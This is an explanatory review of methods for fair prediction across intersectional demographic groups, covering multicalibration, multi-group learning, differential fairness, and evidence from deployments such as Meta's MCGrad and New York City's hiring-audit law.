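The researchers removed SAFER's components one at a time. Removing the steep curve raised the log loss on Adult from 0.43 to 0.57 at an average excess of about 0.1 points. Without the dense tail, the excess on COMPAS stayed near six points however strong the penalty, while the full method reduced it to 1.8.

Removing the gate hurt performance most on German Credit, where the unconstrained network had almost no significant gaps. Without the gate, log loss rose from 0.53 to 0.69 as the penalty grew, which is about the score from predicting 50% for every applicant. With the gate, log loss stayed near 0.53 at the same penalty strength. This is the clearest evidence that penalizing gaps that are only noise can reduce accuracy needlessly.

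The gate made no difference on COMPAS, where most groups had significant gaps. On Adult, it helped only when the penalty was strong. The researchers had expected the gate to help most where real and chance gaps occur together, so they built artificial data with 34 small groups, 24 of which had a true gap of 15 points. At similar log loss, the average excess in the four largest of these was 2.3 points with SAFER, 4.7 without the gate and 4.3 with the simple penalty, but the differences were not statistically significant.

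The artificial data also showed overfitting in the smallest groups. The simple penalty lowered their average gap by 9.0 points on the training data but only 3.7 on the test data. SAFER lowered it by 9.8 points on the training data and 7.1 on the test data.

SAFER still leaves many small groups without reliable protection. In a related test, the same 15-point gap was statistically significant in only 9% of groups with about five truly positive members, compared with 95% of groups with about 120. The researchers recommend treating a group without a significant gap as unresolved, and collecting more data or merging it with similar groups. If they suspect harm in a group too small to test, they suggest examining how the system makes decisions and which features it uses.

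### Estimating rates for sparse groups

Differential fairness, the alternative that Foulds and colleagues proposed, does not account for group size. For any two intersectional groups, the ratio of their probabilities of each outcome must lie between e^(−ε) and e^ε. An ε of zero means identical rates, and an ε of about 0.22 corresponds to the 80% rule, a US guideline that treats a selection rate below 80% of another group's as evidence of discrimination. If a classifier selects 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority, ε is 2.08 whatever the minority's size.

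The difficulty returns when someone has to estimate ε from data. If a group has five members and the classifier selects none of them, its observed selection rate is zero and ε is infinite. Foulds and colleagues avoid this by smoothing, which adds a constant to the number of people with each outcome. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) also mentions this remedy. The answer then depends heavily on the constant. Suppose the only other group is very large and has a selection rate of 25%:

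| Constant added to each count | Estimated selection rate in the group of five | Resulting ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Infinite |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 2.56 |
| 1 | 14.3% | 0.56 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.47 |

With a constant of 10, the group that the classifier rejected entirely even appears to have an advantage.

A more informative approach is to borrow evidence from related groups. In *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, Foulds and colleagues fit models that predict the outcome from protected attributes, so that data on all women help to estimate the rate for black women. When they used a tenth of the training data from the Adult dataset, Bayesian logistic regression predicted test outcomes better than raw counts did (log loss of 0.437 versus 0.458), while adding a constant to the counts barely helped.

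But borrowing can hide unfairness at intersections. A logistic regression with separate terms for race and sex can miss the unfairness of a classifier that accepts only black men and white women, just as GerryFair's regression can. Foulds and colleagues also offer a hierarchical model, which lets a group's estimate depart from the regression's prediction when the group has enough data of its own. For a group of five, the estimate will still depend mostly on the model's assumptions. Foulds and colleagues acknowledge that different models give different values of ε and γ, and propose averaging the models according to how well each fits the data. An auditor who reports one figure for sparse groups should therefore show how much it changes under other reasonable models.

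## Asking for accurate predictions in every group instead of equal rates

Equalising rates loses accuracy because it reverses decisions that the best available predictions support. Multicalibration instead requires a model's predicted probabilities to be accurate within every group in the family. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced the idea in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) and argued that any model can have this property "at essentially no cost to its accuracy".

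### Calibration within every group

A score is calibrated if about 30% of the people who receive a prediction of 0.3 turn out to be positive, and likewise for every other value. A calibrated score can still be wrong about particular groups. Suppose half of the people with a score of 0.3 are women, and 40% of these women and 20% of the men are positive. Overall, 30% are positive, so the score is calibrated at that value, but it is too low for the women and too high for the men.

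Multicalibration rules this out by imposing a condition for every group and every predicted value v:

|v − share of positives among group members with score v| ≤ α

Here α is a small tolerance. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues exempt a fraction α of each group from the condition because some score values occur too rarely to check. Their guarantees cover only groups above a minimum size.

Multicalibration also allows groups to be defined by any recorded information, whereas Kearns and colleagues define subgroups only by protected attributes. If groups depend only on protected attributes, a lender could give everyone the average repayment rate for their combination of those attributes. If 40% of black women repay, every black woman gets 0.4, whatever her income or credit history. These scores are calibrated for every group that protected attributes can define, but they don't distinguish reliable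 borrowers from unreliable ones with the same protected attributes. Adding groups such as "black women with a steady income" would expose the problem.

### Correcting the score one group at a time

The algorithm resembles the repeated audits in subgroup fairness, but the repair is much simpler:

1. Give everyone a score of 0.5, or start from an existing model's predictions.
2. Divide the scores into narrow ranges. For each group and each range, compare the average prediction with the share of positives.
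3. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, add the difference to the score of every group member in that range.
4. Repeat until no sufficiently large set of people needs a correction, then replace the scores in each range with their average.

To score a new person, the program has to apply the same corrections in the same order. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) notes that the original pseudocode omits this step, so its own version saves a list of the updates.

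Each exact correction reduces the squared error, which is the average of (y − p)², where y is the outcome (0 or 1) and p is the prediction. Let w be the share of the population in the set that needs correcting, and d the difference between its share of positives and its average prediction. Adding d to a prediction reduces that person's squared error by 2d(y − p) − d². Since y − p averages d across the set, the average reduction within the set is 2d² − d² = d². Over the whole population:

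reduction in squared error = w × d²

Suppose a set holds 4% of people, and its average prediction is 0.30 but 40% of its members are positive. Raising every prediction in the set by 0.10 reduces the mean squared error across all people by 0.04 × 0.10² = 0.0004. If every prediction in the set was 0.30, the mean squared error within the set falls from 0.25 to 0.24.

This also explains why the algorithm stops. A score of 0.5 for everybody has a squared error of 0.25, and squared error can't be negative, so the algorithm can make at most 625 corrections that each reduce the error by 0.0004. Correcting one group can disturb an overlapping group, but the algorithm can't return to an earlier set of scores, because every correction lowers the total error.

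Corrections can also improve decisions. If everyone in the set has the same score, a correction either leaves them on the same side of a 50% cut-off or moves them to the side that matches the majority of their outcomes, so it can't increase the number of mistakes. A penalty for unequal rates may increase it.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that, for any collection of models, some multicalibrated score has a squared error less than 6α above that of the best model in the collection. With α = 0.01, the permitted excess is 0.06, which is large compared with the error of 0.25 from always predicting 50%. But they also show that if the corrections change a model's predictions substantially, they improve them. Each correction makes the model more complex by adding another rule. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) likewise notes that multicalibration need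 not raise the expected error, provided one is willing to use more complex models.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that multicalibration, like auditing for subgroup fairness, is equivalent to weak agnostic learning of the family of groups. Finding the set to correct is therefore as hard as auditing in the worst case.

The argument about squared error also requires the true average outcome in each set, but a finite sample gives only an estimate. If the estimate is off by e, the same algebra gives a reduction of w × (d² − e²), so the correction does harm whenever the sampling error is larger than the miscalibration. Suppose a score of 0.30 is exactly right for a set of people, but the sample contains only 40 of them. More than a fifth of the time, chance alone will make the observed share differ from 30% by at least ten percentage points, and changing the score to match will make it worse.

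### Matching the best model for each group

Multi-group learning asks for low error directly. Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, start with a collection of candidate models and look for a single predictor that meets this condition in every group:

error in the group ≤ lowest error that any candidate achieves in that group + ε

The best candidate may differ from group to group, and the best model for women can disagree with the best model for black people about black women. Rothblum and Yona proved that one predictor can satisfy the condition for every group at once, even when groups overlap, using a method closely related to multicalibration.

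Tosh and Hsu (2022), in *Simple and Near-Optimal Algorithms for Hidden Stratification and Multi-group Learning*, gave a more direct method. It starts with the candidate that has the lowest overall error, then repeatedly searches for a group on which some candidate clearly beats the current predictor. When it finds one, it adds a rule, applied before the existing ones, that uses that candidate for members of the group and the old predictor for everyone else. If the group is 10% of the population and its error drops from 25% to 20%, the overall error drops by half a percentage point. A predictor that starts with 25% error can therefore go through at most 50 improvements of that size. A rule for black people may undo part of an earlier gain for women, and the search can then return to women, but the overall error still falls at each step.

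This simple procedure needs more data than the theoretical minimum. *Multi-group Learning for Hierarchical Groups* (Samuel Deng and Daniel Hsu, 2024) gives an algorithm that comes close to the minimum when groups nest inside one another, such as women, black women, and black women over 40. It works down the hierarchy and replaces a broad group's model only where a narrower group's own model is clearly better. The result is a single decision tree that people can read. But intersections of protected attributes don't form one natural hierarchy, so someone has to decide whether to split by race or by sex first. Groups left out of the tree have no accuracy guarantee.

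Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022) independently arrived at much the same construction and used it to let outsiders search for groups on which a model could do better. Their paper, *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, borrows from the security industry's practice of paying people who report software bugs. A participant submits a group together with a model that works better for it. The organiser tests the claim on held-out data and, if the improvement is large enough, adds the pair to the deployed model as a new rule. If the new rule raises the error of a group from an earlier submission, the algorithm restores an older version of the model for that group. Nobody has to list the groups in advance, which helps because it is hard to decide which ones to include. But the scheme protects only groups for which someone can find a better model, and participants will probably find more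 improvements for large groups than for small ones.

Multi-group learning avoids the levelling-down objection because it never makes one group's predictions worse to match another's, but it doesn't guarantee equal error rates. If no candidate model has an error rate below 40% for black women or below 10% for white men, a predictor with exactly those error rates meets the condition. The remedy would be better data or better candidate models, which the algorithm doesn't supply.

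### What accurate scores leave unequal

In the earlier example of an employer who predicts every outcome perfectly, the score is multicalibrated for any family of groups, but the employer still selects 60% of black men and white women and 40% of black women and white men. Multicalibration doesn't remove disparities that are present in the recorded outcomes.

Error rates can also differ when predictions are imperfect. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, showed how this follows from arithmetic. Suppose that in both of two groups, 80% of the people whom a classifier flags are truly positive, and that it catches 80% of those who are:

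| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Truly positive | 500 | 250 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 200 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 50 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 6.7% |

A flag means the same thing in each group, yet a harmless member of group A is three times as likely to be flagged. The only cause is that the groups have different base rates, meaning the share of people in each group who are truly positive.

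Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Suppose a calibrated score gives positive people the same average, a, in both groups, and negative people the same average, b. In a group with base rate r, calibration makes the average score equal to r:

r × a + (1 − r) × b = r

Rearranging gives (1 − r) × b = r × (1 − a). If this holds for two different base rates, a must be 1 and b must be 0, so the score must be perfect. If the base rates differ and the score is imperfect, at least one of the three properties must fail.

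Hébert-Johnson and colleagues think it is often better to keep calibration than equal false positive rates. They imagine forecasting rain a year ahead for ten days in two cities. The forecast is 80% for every day in one city and 20% for every day in the other, and it then rains on eight days in the first and two in the second. The dry days therefore had a forecast of 80% in the wetter city and 20% in the drier one. Nobody could have known in advance which days would be dry, so the forecast could hardly have been better, and the difference isn't a sign of carelessness or prejudice. They make a similar point about Tay-Sachs disease, which is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. Lowering the predicted risk for Ashkenazi patients to equalise false positives would deprive them of accurate medical information.

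The argument is persuasive for weather and genetic disease, where the records are fairly reliable and an accurate prediction helps the person it concerns, but it is weaker for lending or policing. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept that past discrimination can justify preferential treatment, and that multicalibration does not address unfair data. In the earlier example of managers who wrongly marked many qualified black women as failures, a score that matches the biased records would pass a multicalibration check, even though a 50% cut-off would reject all of these women.

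### From a multicalibrated score to equal rates

Someone who needs equal error rates can still start from a multicalibrated score and choose the cut-offs afterwards. Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness*, worked out how to do this for overlapping groups, using the same false positive violation as Kearns and colleagues. The best classifier accepts a person whose score is above a threshold that depends on the groups they belong to:

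threshold = (1 + s) / (2 + s)

where s is the sum, over all groups, of λ × (b − m), the same penalty term as in the game between learner and auditor. Here b is the group's share of truly negative cases, m is 1 for members and 0 for others, and λ is positive if the group has too few false positives and negative if it has too many. If no constraint binds, s is zero and the threshold is 50%. If s falls below −2, the classifier accepts everyone with that combination of memberships.

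With k overlapping groups there can be 2^k combinations of memberships, but the formula needs only one λ per group. The algorithm finds these values by raising or lowering each λ according to its group's current violation, then recalculating the thresholds. It never retrains a model, and it needs no recorded outcomes at this stage because it uses the scores instead. A person with a score of 0.3, for example, counts as 0.7 of a negative case. The same score can therefore be used with many fairness rules. An organisation that wants to loosen γ, add a group or drop the constraint can recompute the thresholds from unlabelled data.

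However, this guarantee requires the score to be multicalibrated for the groups, for the decisions of every model in the class it will be compared with, for combinations of the two, and for certain threshold rules that combine group memberships. The resulting classifier's error is at most 5α + 4√α above that of the best fair model in the class. Keeping this bound to about four percentage points requires α = 0.0001, which is far too small to verify with a sample of ordinary size.

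It also works better for dozens of groups than for millions. If the total penalty is capped at 10, the bound on the number of rounds is 490,000 for ten groups and more than 10^18 for the 56 million conjunctions in the largest Census family. In practice, far fewer rounds may be enough. Globus-Harris and colleagues ran 2,000 rounds with γ = 0.01 on Census data from Pennsylvania, with groups defined by sex and by race. The resulting classifier had 19.87% error and a largest violation of 0.0098.

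They also varied γ from 0.003 to 0.01 and describe the increase in error as modest. They don't report the error without a constraint, so the loss in percentage points is unknown. The scores came from ordinary boosted decision trees without multicalibration, which is encouraging for practitioners but means the experiment didn't test the theorem.

Post-processing thus loses as much accuracy as rate constraints do, but the loss occurs only when decisions depart from the score, which itself stays accurate. Post-processing also requires knowing each person's groups at the time of the decision, which Globus-Harris and colleagues note is illegal for attributes such as race in US consumer lending.

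Whether it is better to impose fairness during training or afterwards depends on how strict the requirement is. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) found that constraints during training can give higher accuracy, but in most cases could not reach levels of fairness as high as post-processing did. The likely reason is that the best thresholds for post-processing are easy to find exactly, while the best constrained model is not. Calibrating the scores before choosing thresholds also produced fairer classifiers.

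### When the extra step helps

Since each exact correction lowers the squared error, a model that already minimises error well may have nothing left to correct. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) tested this in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, with more than 45,000 runs of multicalibration algorithms. They used five tabular data sets, two of text and two of images, and models ranging from simple decision trees to language models with 90 million parameters. Each data set had between 10 and 20 overlapping groups, such as "seniors" and "Black women". They compared ordinary training alone with ordinary training followed by either standard calibration, which adjusts all scores with one curve regardless of group, or multicalibration.

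A correction algorithm needs examples that the original model has not trained on, so Hansen and colleagues had to hold some back. When a model received no correction, they used those examples to train it as well. This made the comparison realistic, because multicalibration in practice leaves less data for training the original model, a drawback that the theory of exact corrections leaves out.

On the tabular data, multicalibration did not improve the worst group's calibration error for simple neural networks. The results also varied widely with the algorithms' settings. On ACS Income, accuracy ranged from about 60% to 80%, and the worst group's calibration error from about 0.05 to 0.25. The uncorrected network was close to the best on both measures. A badly chosen setting could therefore reduce accuracy far more than the rate constraints did in most of the subgroup fairness experiments, and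 finding a good setting required a large search.

Multicalibration helped models that were poorly calibrated initially, as well as large image and language models, where more data were available. But standard calibration methods sometimes did nearly as well with much less computation and no settings to tune. One such method, isotonic regression, replaces the scores with the best-fitting step function that never decreases. A sensible approach is to train the model normally, check its calibration in each group, try a standard method if there is a problem, and use multicalibration only if particular groups are still miscalibrated.

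These findings are weak evidence about very large families of groups. With 20 groups, most of them probably large, a model can hardly be very wrong about one of them and still be accurate overall. That may not hold for millions of intersections. Another reason for caution is that Hansen and colleagues report the largest calibration error over all groups without adjusting for group size, so noise in a small group can determine the result and hide an improvement elsewhere.

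Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, propose a measure that deals with this. For each group, they sort people by score and find the score interval where the total difference between outcomes and predictions is largest. They divide that difference by the variation that chance would produce if the scores were perfect, then take the maximum over all groups. A group's influence is roughly proportional to the square root of its size, a compromise between ignoring size and weighting by it fully, as γ does. Without the adjustment for chance variation, the measure was noisy in their experiments on benchmark data.

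### Feeding predictions back into the model

Some of the sensitivity to settings comes from the score ranges. Narrow ranges contain too few people for reliable corrections and wide ones hide real differences, but the standard algorithm needs a width chosen before it starts. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, 2026) analyses a method that postpones this choice. In each round, an ordinary learning algorithm trains a new model on the original features plus the previous round's prediction. When the squared error no longer falls by a set amount, the method stops training and rounds the scores into ranges. MCGrad, which companies use in production, works on the same principle.

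The proof is by contradiction. If the final score were off for some group in some range, a simple correction would reduce the squared error. A learner able to express that correction would have found it, or a better one, and continued. The guarantee therefore depends on which corrections the learner's models can express. For a multicalibration error of at most 0.1 with 20 score ranges, if each update can change only one range, the stopping rule must be so fine that the bound allows 160,000 rounds. If one update can raise some ranges and lower others, 400 rounds are enough.

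Rounding at the end is unavoidable. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon construct a case where the true probability zigzags rapidly around a straight line and the method learns the line. At almost every exact score, people's true probability is then above or below the score by the height of the zigzag. Rounding gives people with nearby scores the same score, so their errors cancel. Their individual scores are still wrong, but no group in the family separates those scored too high from those scored too low.

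The analysis contains no experiments, so it doesn't show whether the method would have beaten ordinary training in the comparison by Hansen and colleagues. A richer learner requires more examples, and Globus-Harris and Livni Navon say the total number needed is not necessarily lower than for standard boosting. The practical advantage is that users can try different score ranges after training, without retraining for each one.

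### How much data multicalibration needs

The original algorithm's guarantee requires very large samples. With a tolerance of 0.1, score ranges 0.1 wide and the smallest group making up 5% of the population, the main term of the required sample size is about 28 million people, before constants and logarithmic factors.

Several results from 2026 greatly reduce such requirements. They use a looser measure of error, which adds up a group's errors over all score values and weights them by the share of people involved, so small groups again get weaker protection. In *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, Okoroafor (2026) reports that Collina and colleagues proved that an error of ε requires about 1/ε³ examples. Noarov and Roth, the paper also reports, nearly matched this number with a score that is a fixed function of each person's data. Their algorithms have to go through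 the groups one by one, whereas Okoroafor's calls an ordinary learner to search the family, as GerryFair does. The table shows the main terms for ε = 0.05 and a family of VC dimension d = 20.

| Method | Main term | Examples, before constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit for any method | 1/ε³ | 8,000 |
| Listing the groups | 1/ε³ + d/ε² | 16,000 |
| Searching with a learner, 2026 | d/ε³ | 160,000 |
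| Searching with a learner, best earlier method | 1/ε⁷ | 1.3 billion |

The last row would be even larger if it included the dependence on the size of the family. Okoroafor proves that, for families of at least moderate complexity, a method relying on a feasible number of searches can't do much better than the third row. Listing the groups needs less data but is impractical when there are millions of them.

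Checking a given score for multicalibration can be harder than producing a multicalibrated one. A fast learner for the family of groups gives a fast auditor for rate-based fairness, but Okoroafor shows that this is not always true for multicalibration. Even with such a learner, estimating a given score's multicalibration error can be NP-hard, so computer scientists expect no efficient method to exist. The difficulty comes from the number of distinct values in the score. A general method needs 2^m searches for a score with m values, which is 1,024 for ten values and about 10^15 for fifty.

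A regulator can avoid this problem by checking a stricter version, swap multicalibration, which lets the auditor choose a different group for each score value. The check takes only 2m searches for a score with m values, or 100 searches for fifty values. Because the stricter error is never smaller than the ordinary one, a score that passes this check also passes the ordinary one. However, the check needs more data, and a score that fails it may still satisfy ordinary multicalibration.

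## Evidence from systems in use

Companies and public agencies have used fairness methods in real decisions, but rarely ones that equalise rates across many groups. The largest published deployment enforces calibration within groups instead.

### MCGrad at Meta

*MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a multicalibration method that Meta has added to hundreds of its models. Together, these models make more than a million corrected predictions a second. Seven of the eight researchers work at Meta, so this is a company's account of its own system, although they have released the code.

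The original multicalibration algorithm needs a list of groups, and Tax and colleagues found that engineers struggled to write one. MCGrad needs only a list of features, such as age and country, and finds the miscalibrated groups itself:

1. The program adds the existing model's prediction to the features as one more input.
2. It trains gradient-boosted decision trees on the recorded outcomes. Each tree sorts people by a few questions about their features and score, and corrects errors that the earlier trees left. One branch might contain women under 30 with scores between 0.2 and 0.3. If more of them are positive than the scores imply, the tree raises their scores.
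3. It rescales all the corrected scores by a constant, usually very close to 1, because the trees deliberately take small steps.
4. It repeats the process with the corrected prediction as the new input.

To protect overall performance, the program checks the log loss on held-out data after each round and keeps only the rounds before that loss first rises. If the first round makes the loss worse, the program keeps the original model.

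The other safeguard requires a minimum amount of evidence in every branch. Each person counts for p(1 − p), where p is their current prediction, and by default the total must reach 20. If everyone in the branch has a prediction of 1%, that takes about 2,000 people. If the predictions are near 50%, about 80 people are enough, though a separate setting requires at least 160. Without this rule, a tree could find a small set of people with low predictions and no positive outcomes, and wrongly lower those predictions to almost zero.

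These safeguards protect average performance but don't protect every group. A group with fewer than 160 training examples can't have its own branch, and the program will keep a round that makes a small group's predictions worse as long as the overall loss falls.

Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad on 11 public data sets by using it to correct logistic regression models. They measured multicalibration error with Guy and colleagues' metric, which adjusts for chance variation. The table shows the average reduction in this error, first over a large, automatically generated set of groups and then over a list of fewer than 15.

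| Method | Generated groups | Listed groups |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56.1% | 54% |
| DFMC, which also uses boosted trees | 11.9% | 51% |
| Isotonic regression | 9.6% | 16% |
| Original multicalibration algorithm | 1.4% | 36% |

MCGrad was the best method on ten data sets for the generated groups, but on only five for the listed groups. Unlike MCGrad, DFMC and the original algorithm used the list as input, so MCGrad's main advantage is finding groups that nobody has named.

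MCGrad also lowered log loss by 10.4% on average and never raised it. Some of this improvement probably has little to do with calibrating groups. Boosted trees can learn combinations of features that a logistic regression misses, so adding them may have produced a stronger model.

### What changed in production

The production results avoid that problem because they start from models that Meta was already using. Tax and colleagues ran live A/B tests on 27 models on a platform called Looper. They compared MCGrad with each model's existing calibration method, Platt scaling, which fits a single curve for everyone. The MCGrad version was significantly better for 24 of the 27 models and replaced the old one. One measure was the area under the precision–recall curve, which reflects how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. Exact figures are available for four models, where this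 area grew by between 1.4% and 33.4%.

On a second platform, production models were compared with and without MCGrad on test data, with 120 models in the first period and 65 in the second.

| | Log loss | Area under precision–recall curve | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models improved, first period | 88.7% | 76.7% | 86.0% |
| Models improved, second period | 80.3% | 75.4% | 86% |
| Median change, first period | −1.39% | +0.32% | −53.8% |
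| Median change, second period | −0.86% | +0.06% | −58.2% |
| Worst tenth of models, first period | +0.02% or worse | −2.07% or worse | +7.6% or worse |
| Worst tenth of models, second period | +1.75% or worse | −4.85% or worse | +26.2% or worse |

The typical model became much better calibrated and very slightly more accurate. A minority of models got worse despite the safeguards. Tax and colleagues looked into a sample of these and mostly blamed engineers' mistakes, such as training and test sets that clearly came from different populations. They also warn that MCGrad can do harm when the population changes after training.

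All of these production figures describe a model's whole population. Log loss, ranking and overall calibration can improve without any particular group benefiting, and Tax and colleagues report no production figures for calibration within groups. The groups also need not be demographic, since the trees can split on any feature an engineer supplies, and some engineers may want only better overall performance. The deployment is good evidence that a multicalibration method can run at very large scale without reducing accuracy for most models, but much weaker evidence about how women, older people or ethnic minorities fared. It provides no evidence about equal selection or error rates, which MCGrad doesn't enforce.

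Tax and colleagues found that engineers would adopt multicalibration only if it needed no tuning and didn't worsen log loss or ranking. Engineers would probably not adopt a constraint on rates, which lowered accuracy in most benchmark tests, unless a law or a manager required it.

### Equal recall in four public programmes

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, equalised an error rate on real government problems. Each programme could help only a limited number of people, so the model was used to choose who should get help first.

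| Setting | What the model predicts | Capacity | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson County, Kansas | Return to jail within a year, among people with a history of mental health need | Outreach to 500 people | White, black and Hispanic people |
| San Jose, California | Serious safety violations in rental housing | Too few inspectors to visit all 4,500 properties each year | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
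| El Salvador | Dropping out of school | Support for 10,000 students | Students well above the usual age for their grade, and all others |
| DonorsChoose, a US crowdfunding site | Classroom projects that will miss their funding target | Help for 1,000 projects | Schools with more and less poverty |

The first three came from partnerships with the agencies. For the fourth, the researchers used public data and a hypothetical programme of the same kind.

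The researchers measured accuracy by precision, the share of those selected who are truly positive, and fairness by the ratio of recall (the true positive rate) between groups. In Johnson County, recall is the share of people heading back to jail whom the programme would reach. Before any adjustment, recall there was about 50% higher for white people than for non-white people, and the disparity in El Salvador reached 250%.

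The correction ranks the people in each group by score and calculates recall, the share of the group's need that the programme would meet, at each point down the list. It then fills the available places so that every group reaches the same recall, which amounts to setting a separate score threshold for each group. Rodolfa and colleagues set the thresholds on one period's data and tested them on a later period, as an agency would have to.

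The adjustment removed most of the disparity and never changed precision by more than one percentage point, which in Johnson County is five people out of 500. None of the four differences in precision was statistically significant, with p-values from 0.47 to 0.84. This doesn't prove there was no loss, but the differences were too small to matter much in practice.

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that scarcity explains part of this. When there are few places, even the people just below the cut-off are quite likely to be positive, so swapping some of them in loses few true positives. Suppose equal recall requires 50 swaps on a list of 500, and the people added have a 50% chance of being positive, compared with 55% for those removed. The list then contains 2.5 fewer true positives on average, which lowers precision by half a percentage point. The researchers expect larger losses where resources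 are less limited, or where the model predicts much better for some groups than for others.

The study doesn't show what happens with many intersecting groups, because each test equalised recall across only two or three groups defined by a single attribute. Even adding a third group caused some difficulty. Hispanic people were about 11% of the Johnson County data, and their results varied more over time than black people's did. A more elaborate method, which picked the best model for each group separately, was especially unreliable for them. It matched the simpler method only when the researchers resampled the data so that Hispanic people made up more than 20%.

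Most intersections are far smaller than that. A group with 1% of the population might get about five of the 500 places, so one place more or less would change its recall by a fifth. Rodolfa and colleagues say that fairness at intersections may conflict with other aims, and leave the question to future work. The tests also used historical records. San Jose's four-month field trial in 2017 confirmed its model's predictions but did not test the fairness adjustment.

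### Hiring audits in New York City

Rates for intersectional groups appear in public documents about hiring software. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have had them audited for bias within the past year and to publish a summary of the audit. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, requires figures for each sex, for each of seven racial and ethnic categories, and for all 14 combinations. For every group, auditors calculate a selection rate and an impact ratio, which is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool only gives scores, they use the share of the group scoring above the median in place of the selection rate.

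In an example in the rule, women's impact ratio is 0.98 and the lowest for any race is 0.84, so every single-attribute ratio is above the 0.8 threshold of the 80% rule. But the ratio for Native American women is 0.789, which a check of sex and race separately would miss. That finding is fragile, because the tool selected seven of the 17 Native American women, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90.

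Ranking the groups in the example by the violation γ would give a very different order. γ is only about 0.0004 for Native American women, because there are so few of them, and 0.013 for white applicants as a whole, who do better than average. The city's measure ignores group size, but the rule lets an auditor leave out the impact ratio for any group with less than 2% of the data, as long as the summary includes the group's size, its selection rate and the reason for the omission. The auditor in the example could therefore omit the only ratio below 0.8.

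Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from breakdowns by race or by race and sex together, so comparing only men with women would have missed them all. The figures don't separate the breakdowns by race from the combined ones, so it isn't possible to tell how often a combined breakdown revealed a problem that race alone would have hidden. Some low ratios are probably noise, since comparing 14 groups with whichever has the highest rate will often produce a large gap by chance.

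Missing data make the results even less certain. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues asked how far a group's selection rate could move if all of these applicants belonged to it:

lowest rate = selected / (applicants + missing)

highest rate = (selected + missing) / (applicants + missing)

In DCWP's example, the race or sex of 250 people is unknown. The tool selected 75 of the 164 people known to be black women, or 46%. The true rate could be as low as 18% if all 250 were black women the tool rejected, or as high as 79% if all were black women it selected. Under this kind of assumption, which Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge is extreme, 70% of the impact ratios in the real audits could be below 0.8. If the applicants with missing data had the same mix of race and sex as everyone else, the share would be 28%.

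Some audits reveal little about any real decision. The rule lets auditors pool data from several employers, who may use different cut-offs, and use test data when there are too few real records. One auditor used randomly generated scores.

The published audits are also unlikely to be representative. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, and employers have wide latitude to decide whether the law covers their software. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

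Local Law 144 requires employers to measure rates, but it sets no minimum impact ratio and doesn't require them to act on a bad result. The rule also doesn't require data on how well the selected candidates performed, so the audits can't show how much equalising rates would reduce accuracy.

### Equal rates across many intersections

A search found no deployed system that constrains rates across many intersections of groups, so the evidence on how much such a constraint reduces accuracy comes from theory and benchmarks. Such a system could exist without public documentation, since companies seldom publish how their models work. Gerchick and colleagues needed hundreds of hours to find even the audits that the law requires employers to make public. Němeček and colleagues note that recent bias audits mostly ignore intersections, so even measurement there is uncommon.

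The nearest example is the Variance Reduction System, which Meta built for housing ads after a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice. It changes who sees an ad in order to reduce disparities between groups. The settlement measures how often an ad appears rather than how many different people see it, and lets Meta apply the system only to small advertisers. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* tested an alternative that showed ads to more people in every group and cost advertisers less, so at least some of the system's extra cost to advertisers came from Meta's design rather than from the aim of reducing disparities.
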